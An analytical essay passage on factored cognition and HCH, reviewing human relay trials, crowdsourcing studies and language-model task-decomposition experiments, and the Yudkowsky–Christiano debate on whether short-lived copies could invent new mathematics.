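The trial doesn't quite show that the relay failed at something one person could easily do, because some relays stopped when nobody picked them up again, and nobody timed the same players working alone on the same problems. Goldhaber and Evans said only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient. When a reader asked what the trial had revealed about factored cognition in general, the reply was that there wasn't much to conclude. The results could have been due to the problems, the mix of players or the software.

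The longest relay had forty-one players, who spent nearly seven hours on one problem. They made substantial progress, but their program still had a bug in one line when the last player finished. Each player had only ten minutes, which was very little time to find the bug in a large program for a complicated problem. On another problem, thirteen attempts produced an answer that was wrong by only about one part in a hundred million.

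One player later said that they sometimes received a ten-page document listing everything people had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the earlier attempts took the whole ten minutes, and at that point a line of copies stops making progress. The player got furthest when a predecessor had left a small job that made sense on its own. For one problem about primes, the next step was a fast test of whether a number is prime, which the player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest.

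To make the notes easier to use, players also put labels in square brackets and struck out text that others could skip. On one messy problem, several players spent their turns tidying the document and listing what to do next. A reader suggested telling one player in every few to only organise the notes. One of the players remembered at least one document in which people had already thought of this.

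The volunteers' success rate of 10 percent is a poor guide to what copies of Hugh could manage. Hugh could practise relay work for years before anyone copied him. He would know his own abbreviations and habits, so he could write shorter notes and trust them more. The volunteers had none of these advantages, and most of them worked on only a few problems.

But copies would be worse than strangers at catching some errors. Forty-one people with different habits failed to fix one line of code. If Hugh tends to miss that kind of bug, all forty-one copies of him will too, and they will probably keep trusting the line because it looks like something they would write. The trial was also easy in that its problems were short. A problem that takes one person ninety minutes needs at least nine turns of ten minutes. The business owner's year needs 8,000 turns of fifteen minutes, so an early error in the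 notes can do damage for far longer.

A tree could also make up for unreliable relays by running many of them. If each relay had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, forty-four relays would give a 99 percent chance that at least one succeeded. Identical copies that start from identical notes would all do the same thing, so Hugh would have to give each relay a different approach. He would also need a way to recognise the right answer. Project Euler's website checks answers, but most research questions have no equivalent.

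### Judging an argument in pieces

Ought's other published trial, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), examined how much people can judge when they see only a small part of the evidence. It used film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert, who was an Ought employee, read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built the best case for the claim from smaller claims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and the claim passed only if every step passed.

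The limit here was on characters rather than minutes. A judge typically saw 200 characters of evidence and 200 of rebuttal, from a review that could be 5,000 characters long. The analysis covered 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument and the most favourable way of combining the judgments, the method classified 69 percent of claims correctly, accepting ten of the twenty-four true claims and one of the twenty-five false ones. With one level it classified 65 percent correctly, too small a difference to show that the extra level helped. Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, and others did worse. One lowered the two-level figure to 55 percent, the same as the best settings achieved when judges saw no evidence. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the method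 works.

The mistakes are more useful than the percentages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotations supporting it, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", which was fairly convincing out of context. The full review made it clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, for example by mentioning that one of them is a college graduate. But the clues were scattered, and it was hard to fit enough of them into a 200-character rebuttal. In other cases a true claim failed because the reviewer had conveyed an opinion over two paragraphs without ever stating it. Judges also had trouble noticing missing evidence. Under one rule for combining judgments, nine false claims were accepted, and in eight of those cases judges had overlooked the absence of a key piece of evidence.

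These errors seem likely to affect copies of a trained person too. Practice would make Hugh more careful about missing evidence, and the real judges disagreed so much that a more consistent group should do better. But however much he practices, he can't know that an activist has a college degree if the passage he receives doesn't mention it. The judges also had help from somebody who had read the whole review, decided what mattered and divided up the argument for them. If every copy in a tree can read only 400 characters, no copy can do that. On the other hand, Ought allowed at most two levels and no follow-up questions, whereas a judge in HCH could ask how old the activists were.

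### Small tasks on crowdsourcing sites

Researchers who study crowd work, in which many people do small paid jobs online, have been dividing up tasks for longer than alignment researchers have, and this sometimes improves the result. *Break It Down* (Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, 2015) compared large arithmetic, sorting and transcription tasks with the same tasks split into small independent ones. The small tasks took longer overall, but people did them better and preferred them, and the work may have stood up better to interruptions. This probably carries over to copies of Hugh, who can use extra labour freely. But people already know how to split all three kinds of task. For example, they can cut a recording into ten-second clips without understanding it as a whole.

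A fresh copy may also lack the benefit of having just done a similar task. In *Chain Reactions*, Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016) gave people sequences of small writing tasks and found that they finished simple tasks faster when the previous task was of the same type. A worker on a crowdsourcing site gets this benefit after the first task, but a new copy gets it only if Hugh warmed up on that type of task before being copied, and he can't warm up on every type.

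Earlier systems for tasks with many interdependent parts had relied on a few people to keep track of the whole. *The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016), by Kittur, Hahn and colleagues, mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether a coherent overview could come entirely from small contributions. Workers gathered and combined information from the web to answer questions such as how to unclog a bathroom drain (Carnegie Mellon University, 2016). Their answers compared well with leading web pages on the same topics.

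This result is more encouraging for HCH than the relay. If strangers can produce a coherent article without any of them overseeing the whole, copies of one practised person should be able to as well. But the researchers designed the stages of the work in advance, much as the programs in the complexity proofs fix how to split every question. Plenty of people also know how to unclog a drain, so the workers only had to find and organise existing knowledge, whereas the mathematician with her conjecture needs something that nobody has written yet.

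When the goal is less predictable, a plan made in advance can hinder people, who may learn halfway through that the remaining steps are wrong. HCH should do better here, because each copy can write its next question after reading the last answer. But a copy that discovers it is working on the wrong question can only report this upward, and whoever asked needs enough time left to understand the report and think of something better. If Hugh has time for only three questions, he can change his plan at most twice.

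## Trials with language models that each handle a small piece

The longest relay of programmers had 41 turns, but the business owner's year of study needs 8,000. Nobody is likely to hire 8,000 people to study contract law for 15 minutes each. Language models make relays of this length affordable, and researchers have run one with more than a million turns.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. In one call, the model receives a text and writes a reply. Its context window is the most text it can handle at once. A call resembles a node because it always starts from the same state, and anything the model worked out is lost unless it is in the reply. Some systems also delegate as a node does. One example is the self-calling models of Yang and colleagues, which *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) also studies.

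But a call has a limit on text rather than on time. OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, has a window of 272,000 tokens, or about 204,000 words, which Hugh would need more than thirteen hours to read. The whole 120,000-word history book would fit at once. Newer models can hold more. According to OpenAI's figures, reported by Simon Willison, GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 96.3 percent on a retrieval test with eight items hidden in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens.

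A model also works much faster than Hugh. It has already learned a great deal of law and mathematics in training, so its success on a legal question wouldn't show that short-lived workers can learn law. Two copies of Hugh in the same state would respond identically, but two calls to a model with the same input may give different replies, because the model usually chooses its words partly at random.

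### A million moves with the plan supplied

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for twenty disks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, complete the twenty-disk puzzle without a mistake.

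Each call received the general strategy, the previous move and the current positions of the disks, and returned the next move and the resulting positions. This is the same procedure as Ought's iteration, with notes that never grow.

A worker who makes one mistake in a thousand moves would make about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle, and the chance of making none is less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵. Meyerson and colleagues therefore made several calls for every move and accepted an answer once it was k votes ahead of any other. If each call is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to a single alternative, the correct answer wins with probability

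1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.999 and an answer needs a lead of k = 3 votes to win, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is about 99.9 percent. With p = 0.99, a lead of three votes gives only a 34 percent chance, but a lead of four gives 99 percent. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long relays remain practical.

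Very short turns are an advantage for this kind of work. If each call had to make a thousand moves, several calls would have to agree on the whole sequence, and few would get through it without a mistake. The paper's formulas imply that, at p = 0.99, this would cost more than ten thousand times as much as one move per call. The system also discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such replies often came from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong.

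The voting depends on different calls making different mistakes. In two test runs on the same 10,000 positions, no position produced an error in both. But in the full run, some moves were unusually hard, and one took eighteen rounds of voting. Identical copies of Hugh would all cast the same vote, so he would again have to give each a different approach.

So mistakes don't have to accumulate over a long chain of workers, which was one of the worries about the owner's 8,000 turns. The puzzle doesn't test the other worries, because everything the next worker needs to know about the last million moves fits in one short message, and Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy. They did this to separate carrying out a plan from having the insight behind it, and they describe finding the best way to split up a task as an open question. Hugh's copies could prove lemmas A, B and C this reliably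 and still fail if those were the wrong lemmas.

### Splitting an input that is too long to read

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, leave more of the splitting to the model. Their system stores the input as a variable in a programming environment, and the top-level model receives only a few facts about it, such as its length and opening words. The model then writes code to look at parts of the input, cut it into slices and make further model calls on the slices. The variable works as a pointer, like the one that let Hugh delegate work on a book he hadn't read.

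Two of their tests resemble the history book problem. One, OOLONG, has 131,000 tokens of short questions, and the answer depends on nearly every line. The other, OOLONG-Pairs, has only 32,000 tokens, which fit easily in GPT-5's context window, but the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries. The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5 and for Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model.

| System | GPT-5, every line | GPT-5, every pair | Qwen3-Coder, every line | Qwen3-Coder, every pair |
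|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reads the input directly | 44.0 | 0.1 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Code, no further calls | 36.0 | 43.9 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| Code, one level of calls | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Code, two levels | 56.5 | 65.5 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Code, three levels | 58.0 | 76.0 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-5 got almost nothing right on the pairs test when it had the whole input in its context. With code and three levels of calls it scored 76, even though the calls below the top went to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. So a single worker who has read everything may do worse than many workers who each compare a few passages. The pairs test has only twenty questions, so the exact differences between levels don't mean much.

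The code also removes a limit that applied to Hugh, who had to write every question and read every answer himself. A model can write a short loop that asks the same question about ten thousand slices and stores the answers without reading them all. If Hugh may write programs too, he can ask far more questions in fifteen minutes, as long as they all fit one template.

Extra levels didn't help Qwen3-Coder in the same way. On the test that needs every line, its score fell from 48 with one level to 26 with two. Zhang and colleagues attribute its poor results at greater depth to mistakes in its code, which spread when the calls below it also have to write code. A deeper tree seems to need nodes that are already fairly good at managing calls to others. On a search through a thousand documents, however, Qwen3-Coder did better with the extra levels.

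On a benchmark of long reasoning problems whose parts depend on one another, GPT-5.2 solved 38.7 percent alone and 50.6 percent with the recursive system. With hints from the researchers on how to split the problems, it solved 65.6 percent. In mathematics, the model scored 26.0 percent alone, only 5.6 percent when it chose how to split the problems, and 32.0 percent with the hints. In computer science, the scores in the same order were 40.4, 11.0 and 46.0 percent.

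In two of the five subjects, dividing the work lowered the model's score unless it was told how to divide it. In chess, dividing the work without hints raised the score from 36.6 to 93.0 percent, but part of that gain may come from being able to run code. Practice at splitting also seems to help. On OOLONG, worked examples in the instructions improved both GPT-5's first attempt at a split and its final score, even when the examples came from unrelated tasks. This is some support for the idea that Hugh could train as a node before anyone copied him.

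### Tasks that lose when a team shares them

Zhang and colleagues chose tasks with too much text for one reader. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of practical work. An agent here is a language model that takes actions, such as searching the web, and reads the results. The study covered nine models and 260 combinations of model, task and type of organisation. The members of each team shared the same maximum number of rounds as the single agent had, so each member had fewer.

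Teams did best at financial analysis. A single agent succeeded on 34.9 percent of those tasks on average, and a team under a coordinator succeeded on 63.1 percent, a relative gain of 80.8 percent. As in Cotra's house search, the work could be divided. One member could examine regulatory filings while others checked other sources, and the coordinator needed only their findings.

Teams did worst at planning in the game Minecraft, where single agents succeeded 56.8 percent of the time and every type of team did between 39 and 70 percent worse. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A coordinated team had one member research the recipe and another check the inventory, although the recipe took one step to find and everyone could already see the inventory. On real software repairs, all the teams did slightly worse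 than the single agent, and on web browsing, office work and command-line tasks, the result depended on how the team was organised.

This result is less damaging to HCH than it looks, because Hugh doesn't have to delegate. If he can make a wall in three steps, he makes it without consulting his copies. Each copy in a tree also has its full fifteen minutes, however many others there are, while Kim and colleagues divided a fixed number of rounds among the team members. Their experiment shows what happens when a team shares a short sequential task that one worker could finish. The open question for HCH is whether a tree can complete long sequential tasks that no copy can finish alone, and the experiment didn't include an agent working alone that ran out of time halfway.

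The loss of information between agents carries over to human consultation trees. A single agent can look back at everything it has done, while members of a team have access to each other's work only through messages. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors caused 17.2 times as much extra work as with a single agent in teams whose members never compared results, and 4.4 times as much in teams with a coordinator that checked them. These estimates come from the records of the runs. Measured by failed tasks, however, the error rates of teams were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

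Their statistical model, based on the models' abilities and several measures of coordination, explains about 37 percent of the variation in performance. It also suggests using a team tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than 45 percent of the time. A single agent scored below that threshold on the financial tasks and above it on the Minecraft tasks, so part of the contrast between them may reflect how much room a single agent left for improvement.

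Larger teams also cost more to run, though this doesn't matter to the thought experiment. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, while total use kept rising as the team grew.

### One long chain against many short ones

For some sequential tasks, adding more workers provably can't help if they work separately. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares one long chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, with many short ones. The short chains all start from the same problem and run independently, and a majority vote or a checker then selects the answer.

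Their problem is to find out which points in a network are connected. In the simplest case, there are two separate paths of equal length. The reasoner is given the start of one path, s, and the far ends of both, t₁ and t₂, and has to say which far end is connected to s. The points have random labels, and the reasoner can only look up the neighbours of one point at a time. L − 1 look-ups are enough for paths of length L. With (L − 2)/2 or fewer, the chance of a right answer is exactly one half.

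For a path of length 1,024, a reasoner can answer the question with 1,023 look-ups, but with 511 it can do no better than a coin toss. Taking a vote among a million reasoners with 511 look-ups each doesn't help, because none of them has any evidence about the answer.

Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small models on a harder network, a series of junctions that each have a short route onward, a long route and a dead end. Models trained only on shortest routes could not look ahead, so they guessed at each junction. With d junctions, their chance of finding the shortest route was about 1 in 3 × 4ᵈ⁻¹, or 1 in 768 for five junctions. A 95 percent chance of at least one chain succeeding would require about 2,300 chains for five junctions and 2.4 million for ten. A model trained on complete searches, including the wrong turns, solved the five-junction problem every time with a single longer chain.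 Three larger models, each with about 32 billion parameters, also did better with long chains on a similar problem.

None of this directly limits HCH, because the copies in a tree don't have to work independently. Hugh can have them walk the path by repeated halving, as with the 1,024 operations, if each copy reports the last two points it reached so that the next one knows which way to go. The tree then gets the right answer with at most one look-up per copy, whereas any number of independent reasoners with 511 look-ups each would fail. Mirtaheri and colleagues count every method other than independent chains as sequential, so by their definition a tree whose later questions depend on earlier answers is sequential, like the long chain.

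The theorem does apply to a tree that uses its copies badly, for example by sending the whole question to a million of them and taking a vote. The theorem also assumes that a model's reasoning works like a series of look-ups, which Mirtaheri and colleagues support with experiments but haven't proved. A separate theorem avoids this assumption, but it relies on an unproven conjecture about complexity classes and covers only short chains whose length stays fixed as the network grows.

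Longer reasoning isn't always better. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared different answers by the same model to the same question. Picking the answer with the shortest reasoning chain raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 2.2 to 15.7 percentage points over a random pick. This is compatible with the proof, because a model that can stop at any point may write a long chain when it is failing to solve the problem, and stopping it earlier wouldn't necessarily have produced the right answer.

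### Cutting the chain and continuing from notes

The closest test of a short time limit would split one long piece of reasoning into turns, provide each turn with only a short note from the one before, and keep the total amount of work the same. Cao and Xie (2026) ran a very similar test in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*.

Cao and Xie gave a small model 64 separate multiplication problems to solve in order, with at most 49,152 tokens in total. When the model kept everything it had written, it got 46.9 percent of the problems right, and fewer than 5 percent of the last few. They then stopped it every 2,048 tokens and let it continue with only the original problems and up to 256 tokens of carried text. The model scored 74.0 percent when that text was the last 256 tokens it had written, 82.2 percent when it was notes from a second model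 they had trained to write them, and 87.5 percent when a fixed rule was used to state which problems were done and which was in progress.

The short-lived workers won easily here, but the task suited them because the multiplications were independent, so a successor needed to know little more than where to start. Notes written without training could still mislead the solver. In one case, the note-writer presented the current multiplication as a complete problem, and the solver finished it and treated the whole task as complete.

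The way Cao and Xie trained the note-writer gives a more exact meaning to the idea of good notes. They took the first 4,096 tokens of a model's reasoning and sampled several ways in which the model might continue. For each token of a continuation, they compared how likely the model found it with the notes and with the full reasoning:

Δ = log P(token | question, notes) − log P(token | question, full reasoning).

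If the average of Δ over many continuations is near zero, a successor with the notes carries on much as the original would have. But a plain average favoured notes that just copied the last few lines, because those lines predict most of what comes next. Cao and Xie therefore gave more weight to the places where the last lines alone predicted badly. The mathematician's note "tried induction, didn't work" had a similar problem, because it was enough for the next few minutes but left out what her successor would need an hour later.

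On harder mathematics and logic puzzles, with a limit of 32,000 tokens, reasoning with the trained notes beat unbroken reasoning in all nine comparisons, by up to 7.7 percentage points. With 128,000 tokens, the lead on a set of competition problems was ten points. The limit counts only the problem-solving model's tokens, not the note-writer's, so the comparison isn't quite equal.

A shorter test had the opposite result. *Register Tokens for Bounded-State Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used a different kind of model, which refines a block of text rather than writing it word by word. The model had 1,024 tokens for each attempt at a set of school mathematics problems. It scored 63.2 with the full text in view and 48.9 when those tokens were split into eight turns.

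The two results are consistent if cutting a task into pieces always loses something and helps only when the worker has begun to deteriorate. The small model in the multiplication test got worse as its earlier work accumulated in its context. Over 1,024 tokens there was probably little deterioration to prevent, so cutting only hurt performance. People also get tired and distracted, but a mathematician in her second year on a conjecture usually understands it better than she did in the first week. Hugh's copies would therefore suffer the loss without getting much of the benefit that Cao and Xie measured.

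Much of what a worker writes along the way seems to be disposable. In *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the instructions and the last few thousand tokens in a model's context and dropped everything between them. This let existing models run three times as fast with no loss of performance. For example, once a model has added 42 and 84, it can continue from the sum without the working. When the instructions were dropped too, the model lost track of which problem it was solving. The researchers compared methods by thinking time rather than by tokens, and they attribute their method's better results to writing more tokens in the same time, not to better tokens.

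Workers can also learn to write for their successors. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) describes training a model that always reasons in fixed-size chunks and carries only a short piece of text from each chunk to the next. Because the model's success depends on that text, it learns to put useful information there.

### The same games with more of the past kept

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting, so it tests learning during the task more than the arithmetic problems do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent under one arrangement and 99.9 percent under another.

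The two harnesses (the software that connects the model to the game) differ in what the model keeps from earlier in the game. In the Standard harness, Astra carried forward notes that it selected. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own context management tools, which preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction to shorten long conversations so that the model could continue them. The headline scores also come from different reasoning effort settings. At the highest setting, the model scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 98.6 percent with the Provider Adapter harness.

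Astra did much better when the system kept its earlier reasoning and compacted long conversations than when it had only the notes it had chosen to keep. ARC Prize changed both things at once, so the effect of each can't be separated using these scores. The scores also don't show that notes are inadequate, since better or longer ones might have closed some of the gap.

The scores at different effort settings hint at what went wrong. They ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent under the Standard harness, depending on how much Astra thought, but only from 96.7 to 99.9 percent under the harness that kept its reasoning. In the games that Astra solved under both, keeping the reasoning also made the runs about 3.7 times as fast and cut token use by 49 percent.

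OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a likely explanation, based on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its original score suggested, and it too published only the combined effect of the changes. But its account is consistent with the behavior of the players in the relay who spent their ten minutes reading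 what others had tried.

The system kept only text, and the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, never changed. So in principle a relay of short-lived workers could have passed on the same material, if each had time to read it. A model can reread tens of thousands of words before each move, while Hugh would use up his fifteen minutes on a fraction of that.

Files may also serve the purpose. Strands Agents, a developer of agent software, claims that the model Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with basic tools for running commands and handling files, against 30.16 percent without its harness. NVIDIA claims 100 percent for the same model inside its own agent system. Both developers are reporting on their own products, and tools do more than store notes. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra run code, and Astra wrote programs that modelled a game's rules and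 searched for good moves. These games have fixed rules and definite goals, so a player can put nearly everything it has learned about one into a short file. The business owner would have to carry far more from one session to the next.

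## Learning a subject that no copy has time to learn

The business owner can at least begin with textbooks, because generations of lawyers have worked out contract law and written it down. But to answer some questions, copies of Hugh would have to invent the concepts of a subject that doesn't exist yet, and every later copy would have to learn those concepts before using them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that copies who live for a day could do this. Christiano had once challenged him to name something such a system couldn't do, and Yudkowsky published his example in 2018.

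### An invention with no everyday picture

Each copy in the example runs for at most one day in total. It is smart but has learned little mathematics. It starts with arithmetic and can understand algebra by the end of the day. The problem is how any number of such copies could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. Yudkowsky ruled out in advance having the copies simply carry out the steps of a Turing machine that runs an artificial general intelligence.

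Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce its error. Simple methods use only the slopes, which measure how fast the error changes with each weight. A better adjustment also takes into account how the slopes themselves change. The Hessian is the table of those changes, with a row and a column for every weight. For a million weights it has a trillion entries, so the Hessian-free method never computes the full table and computes only how the slopes change along one chosen direction at a time.

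Yudkowsky wanted an invention that people can't grasp by comparing it to something familiar. A second derivative alone wasn't enough, because anyone who has been in a car can think of it as acceleration. But an engineer can't work out from the feeling of acceleration how to get the effect of a trillion numbers without computing them. He thought someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with a good metaphor for the method, even if one existed. He granted that the example was a little out of date, since nobody used the method any more.

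Christiano had once described to Yudkowsky how a large tree might look in practice, with people who live for a single day passing around one another's phone numbers and none of them understanding the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but follows written rules that produce Chinese answers. He accepted that such a room could understand Chinese even though the person inside didn't. But he couldn't see how copies who learn algebra in a day could together form a system that designs with Hessian-free optimization, unless each copy acted as an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. He wasn't sure that a system of one-day people of below-average intelligence would ever invent the wheel.

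Christiano replied that the obvious way to convince Yudkowsky was to run the experiment, though not with this example, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. He expected to manage tasks that looked even harder to him, but he didn't know what Yudkowsky would count as harder. Later in the exchange he described a closely related dispute as "a disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work", and hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and trying those tasks.

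He also agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't think this was a great obstacle, because even people with only a short time will eventually converge on good enough answers. This is easy to believe of a single person with a long life. Yudkowsky objected to the one-day limit, but said that a civilization of long-lived Christianos would ease the difficulty and that he expected it could do nice things.

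### The days of the people in the tree

Christiano's guess about cousin_it's tree of one-day copies was at least as bold, because going from no calculus to general relativity means inventing calculus, extending it to curved spaces and then finding the right theory of gravity. cousin_it objected that a day was too short to become fluent in calculus, and asked Christiano to describe the typical days of people at different levels of the tree.

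Some of those days are easy to imagine. Suppose a copy who knows algebra has to say how steep the curve y = x² is at x = 3. Between 3 and 3.1 the curve rises by 0.61, which is 6.1 times the distance along. Between 3 and 3.01 the figure is 6.01. The copy reports that it seems to approach 6. Another copy repeats the calculation with letters:

((x + h)² − x²)/h = 2x + h.

As h shrinks, this approaches 2x, so the copy proposes the word "steepness" for that value. A third copy proves that the steepness of a sum is the sum of the steepnesses. The tree stores the definition and the lemma, and a fourth copy spends its day turning them into a half-hour lesson with worked examples.

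A later copy who needs the lowest point of y = x² − 6x reads the lesson, writes down the steepness 2x − 6, sets it to zero and finds x = 3, without learning how anyone arrived at the definition. Mathematics students rely on earlier work in much the same way, and much of mathematics consists of results that people can use without reconstructing their proofs.

The difficulty is that every copy starts the day knowing only arithmetic. If the lessons it needs take ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓₖ hours and the new work takes w hours, then

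ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₖ + w ≤ t.

In Yudkowsky's example, a copy understands algebra only by the end of the day, so it has no time left to use it and w is zero. The tree therefore has to shorten the algebra lesson before any copy can invent steepness, and shorten the lessons on both algebra and steepness before any copy can build on steepness. If a good lesson takes half an hour per concept, a copy with eight hours can learn fifteen concepts and have half an hour left to use them.

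Copies can help by specializing. Suppose the geometry of curved spaces and the physics of gravity each take five hours to learn. No copy can learn both in a day, but one can learn the geometry and another the physics. Christiano's forecast assumed pointers, which can refer to saved copies. In the scheme Ought describes, a third copy can ask the geometer a question and receive an answer along with a pointer to the geometer's new state. The old pointer still works, so if the conversation doesn't help, the third copy can return to the geometer as she was before it.

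But the third copy understands neither subject. It has to recognise from the other two copies' descriptions alone that the geometer knows how to express something the physicist wants. Albert Einstein was in a better position when he asked the mathematician Marcel Grossmann for help with the geometry of general relativity, because he already knew the physics and spent years learning to use the geometry himself.

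### Practice that nobody finishes

A copy can follow a lesson without becoming fluent in the subject. After reading about steepness, it can calculate steepness when told to. A fluent person can also recognise that finding the cheapest shape for a tin can is a problem about steepness, even if the word never appears. Suppose this fluency takes forty hours of practice. Five one-day copies can do forty hours between them, but none of them will have had more than eight. Even with excellent notes from the other four, the fifth has to start practising from the beginning.

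At this step, adding more copies stops helping. The tree can define the concept, prove lemmas about it and store them, but no copy has time to become familiar with it. If only someone familiar with this concept can discover the next one, no copy will discover it.

The obvious remedy is to teach better, and a tree would be unusually good at improving its lessons because all copies of Hugh start in the same state. An ordinary teacher's pupils differ, so the teacher can't easily tell whether a lesson failed because it was bad or because the class was tired. The tree could try a thousand versions of a lesson, each on a different copy, and then test every copy on the same unseen problems. It could keep the best versions, vary them and test again until it had a lesson tailored to Hugh.

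Calculus took some of the best mathematicians in Europe to invent, and many teenagers now learn it. But even after centuries of improvement in teaching, a first course still takes perhaps 150 hours of classes and homework, or nineteen working days. A tailored lesson could plausibly be much shorter, but to leave a copy half a day for its own work, it would have to take only four hours, nearly a fortyfold reduction. General relativity also requires other subjects besides calculus. Nobody knows whether there is a minimum amount of practice that no lesson can remove, and cousin_it's objection depends on there being one.

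The Hessian-free method illustrates how much a copy could do without becoming fluent. If g(w) is the list of slopes when the weights are w, then the effect of the Hessian H in a direction v is approximately

Hv ≈ (g(w + εv) − g(w))/ε,

where ε is a small number. For an error of x² + 3xy, with two weights x and y, the slopes are 2x + 3y and 3x. At x = 2 and y = 1 they are 7 and 6. Increase both weights by 0.1 and they become 7.5 and 6.3. The changes, divided by 0.1, are 5 and 3, which is exactly what multiplying by the Hessian would give.

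A copy who knows only arithmetic could do that subtraction and division. A copy with a short lesson on slopes might discover the shortcut, if somebody asked how to find the combined effect of a table without filling it in. But whoever asks has to know that curvature would improve the training, and that the rest of the algorithm needs only the table's effect in one direction at a time. A person would expect to learn those things by working with calculus for a while. So part of Yudkowsky's challenge is easy to divide among copies, and the rest is mostly choosing what to ask.

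### A theory that only the shared memory contains

Perhaps no copy has to be fluent in the subject. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* considers how copies of a person who doesn't know calculus could work out how to build a rocket. Zhu thought this sounded difficult for weak HCH but possible for strong HCH. The shared memory would hold the accumulated knowledge, and the copies would carry out the steps of a larger thinking system, like ants in a colony. Zhu was still somewhat confused about the details and wanted somebody to work them out.

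This is more plausible for checking a theory than for finding one. Harth gives an example from a linear algebra textbook, an exercise that asks for a proof that a certain kind of operator can't exist. His proof breaks into seven claims. One of them is

λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾,

which anyone who remembers school algebra can confirm by multiplying out the bracket. They don't need to know what an operator is, or why the equation matters. Another claim requires looking up a theorem but not understanding why it is true. Enough workers of this kind could check a very long proof and keep errors out of the shared memory. Harth points out, however, that this doesn't carry over to somebody who has to find the proof, because the seven claims came from a person who already understood the exercise.

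Workers could also find proofs by trying every possible sequence of steps. With ten choices at each step, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences of fifty steps, so this works only in a tree so large that we would learn little from it about what thinking can achieve. To do better, workers need good instructions in the shared memory on what to try next, and someone has to write those too.

Zhu offers a different reason for optimism, which is that difficult insights come from chains of easier ones. Suppose that a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. Suppose also that a person with an IQ of 160 needs a century to make the progress that the first would make in a year, and that the same ratio holds between 160 and 140 and between 140 and 120. Then somebody with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in

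2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2 billion years.

Two billion years is about 730 billion days. At ten queries per copy, a tree with thirteen levels contains more than a trillion copies, so cousin_it's tree would need only three more levels to supply that many days of work. The ratios are guesses, and a person who is stuck for a century might never become unstuck. But even if every step of the argument holds, it concerns one person who remembers the first billion years during the second. A trillion one-day copies have as much time in total, but each starts its day knowing only arithmetic.

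The ant comparison is also close to the route that Yudkowsky excluded. If copies who understand nothing can produce new mathematics by following the instructions in the shared memory, then the mathematical skill is in the instructions. Whether that counts as a success for the copies depends on what the tree is meant to show, but anyone who uses the comparison still has to explain where the instructions came from.

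### One hour against a hundred years

Harth compares H, a person at the top of a tree of one-hour copies, with D, a single person who thinks for a hundred years. He argues that D's understanding of a problem also comes in pieces, so it is wrong to say that H has to break the problem into pieces while D simply understands it.

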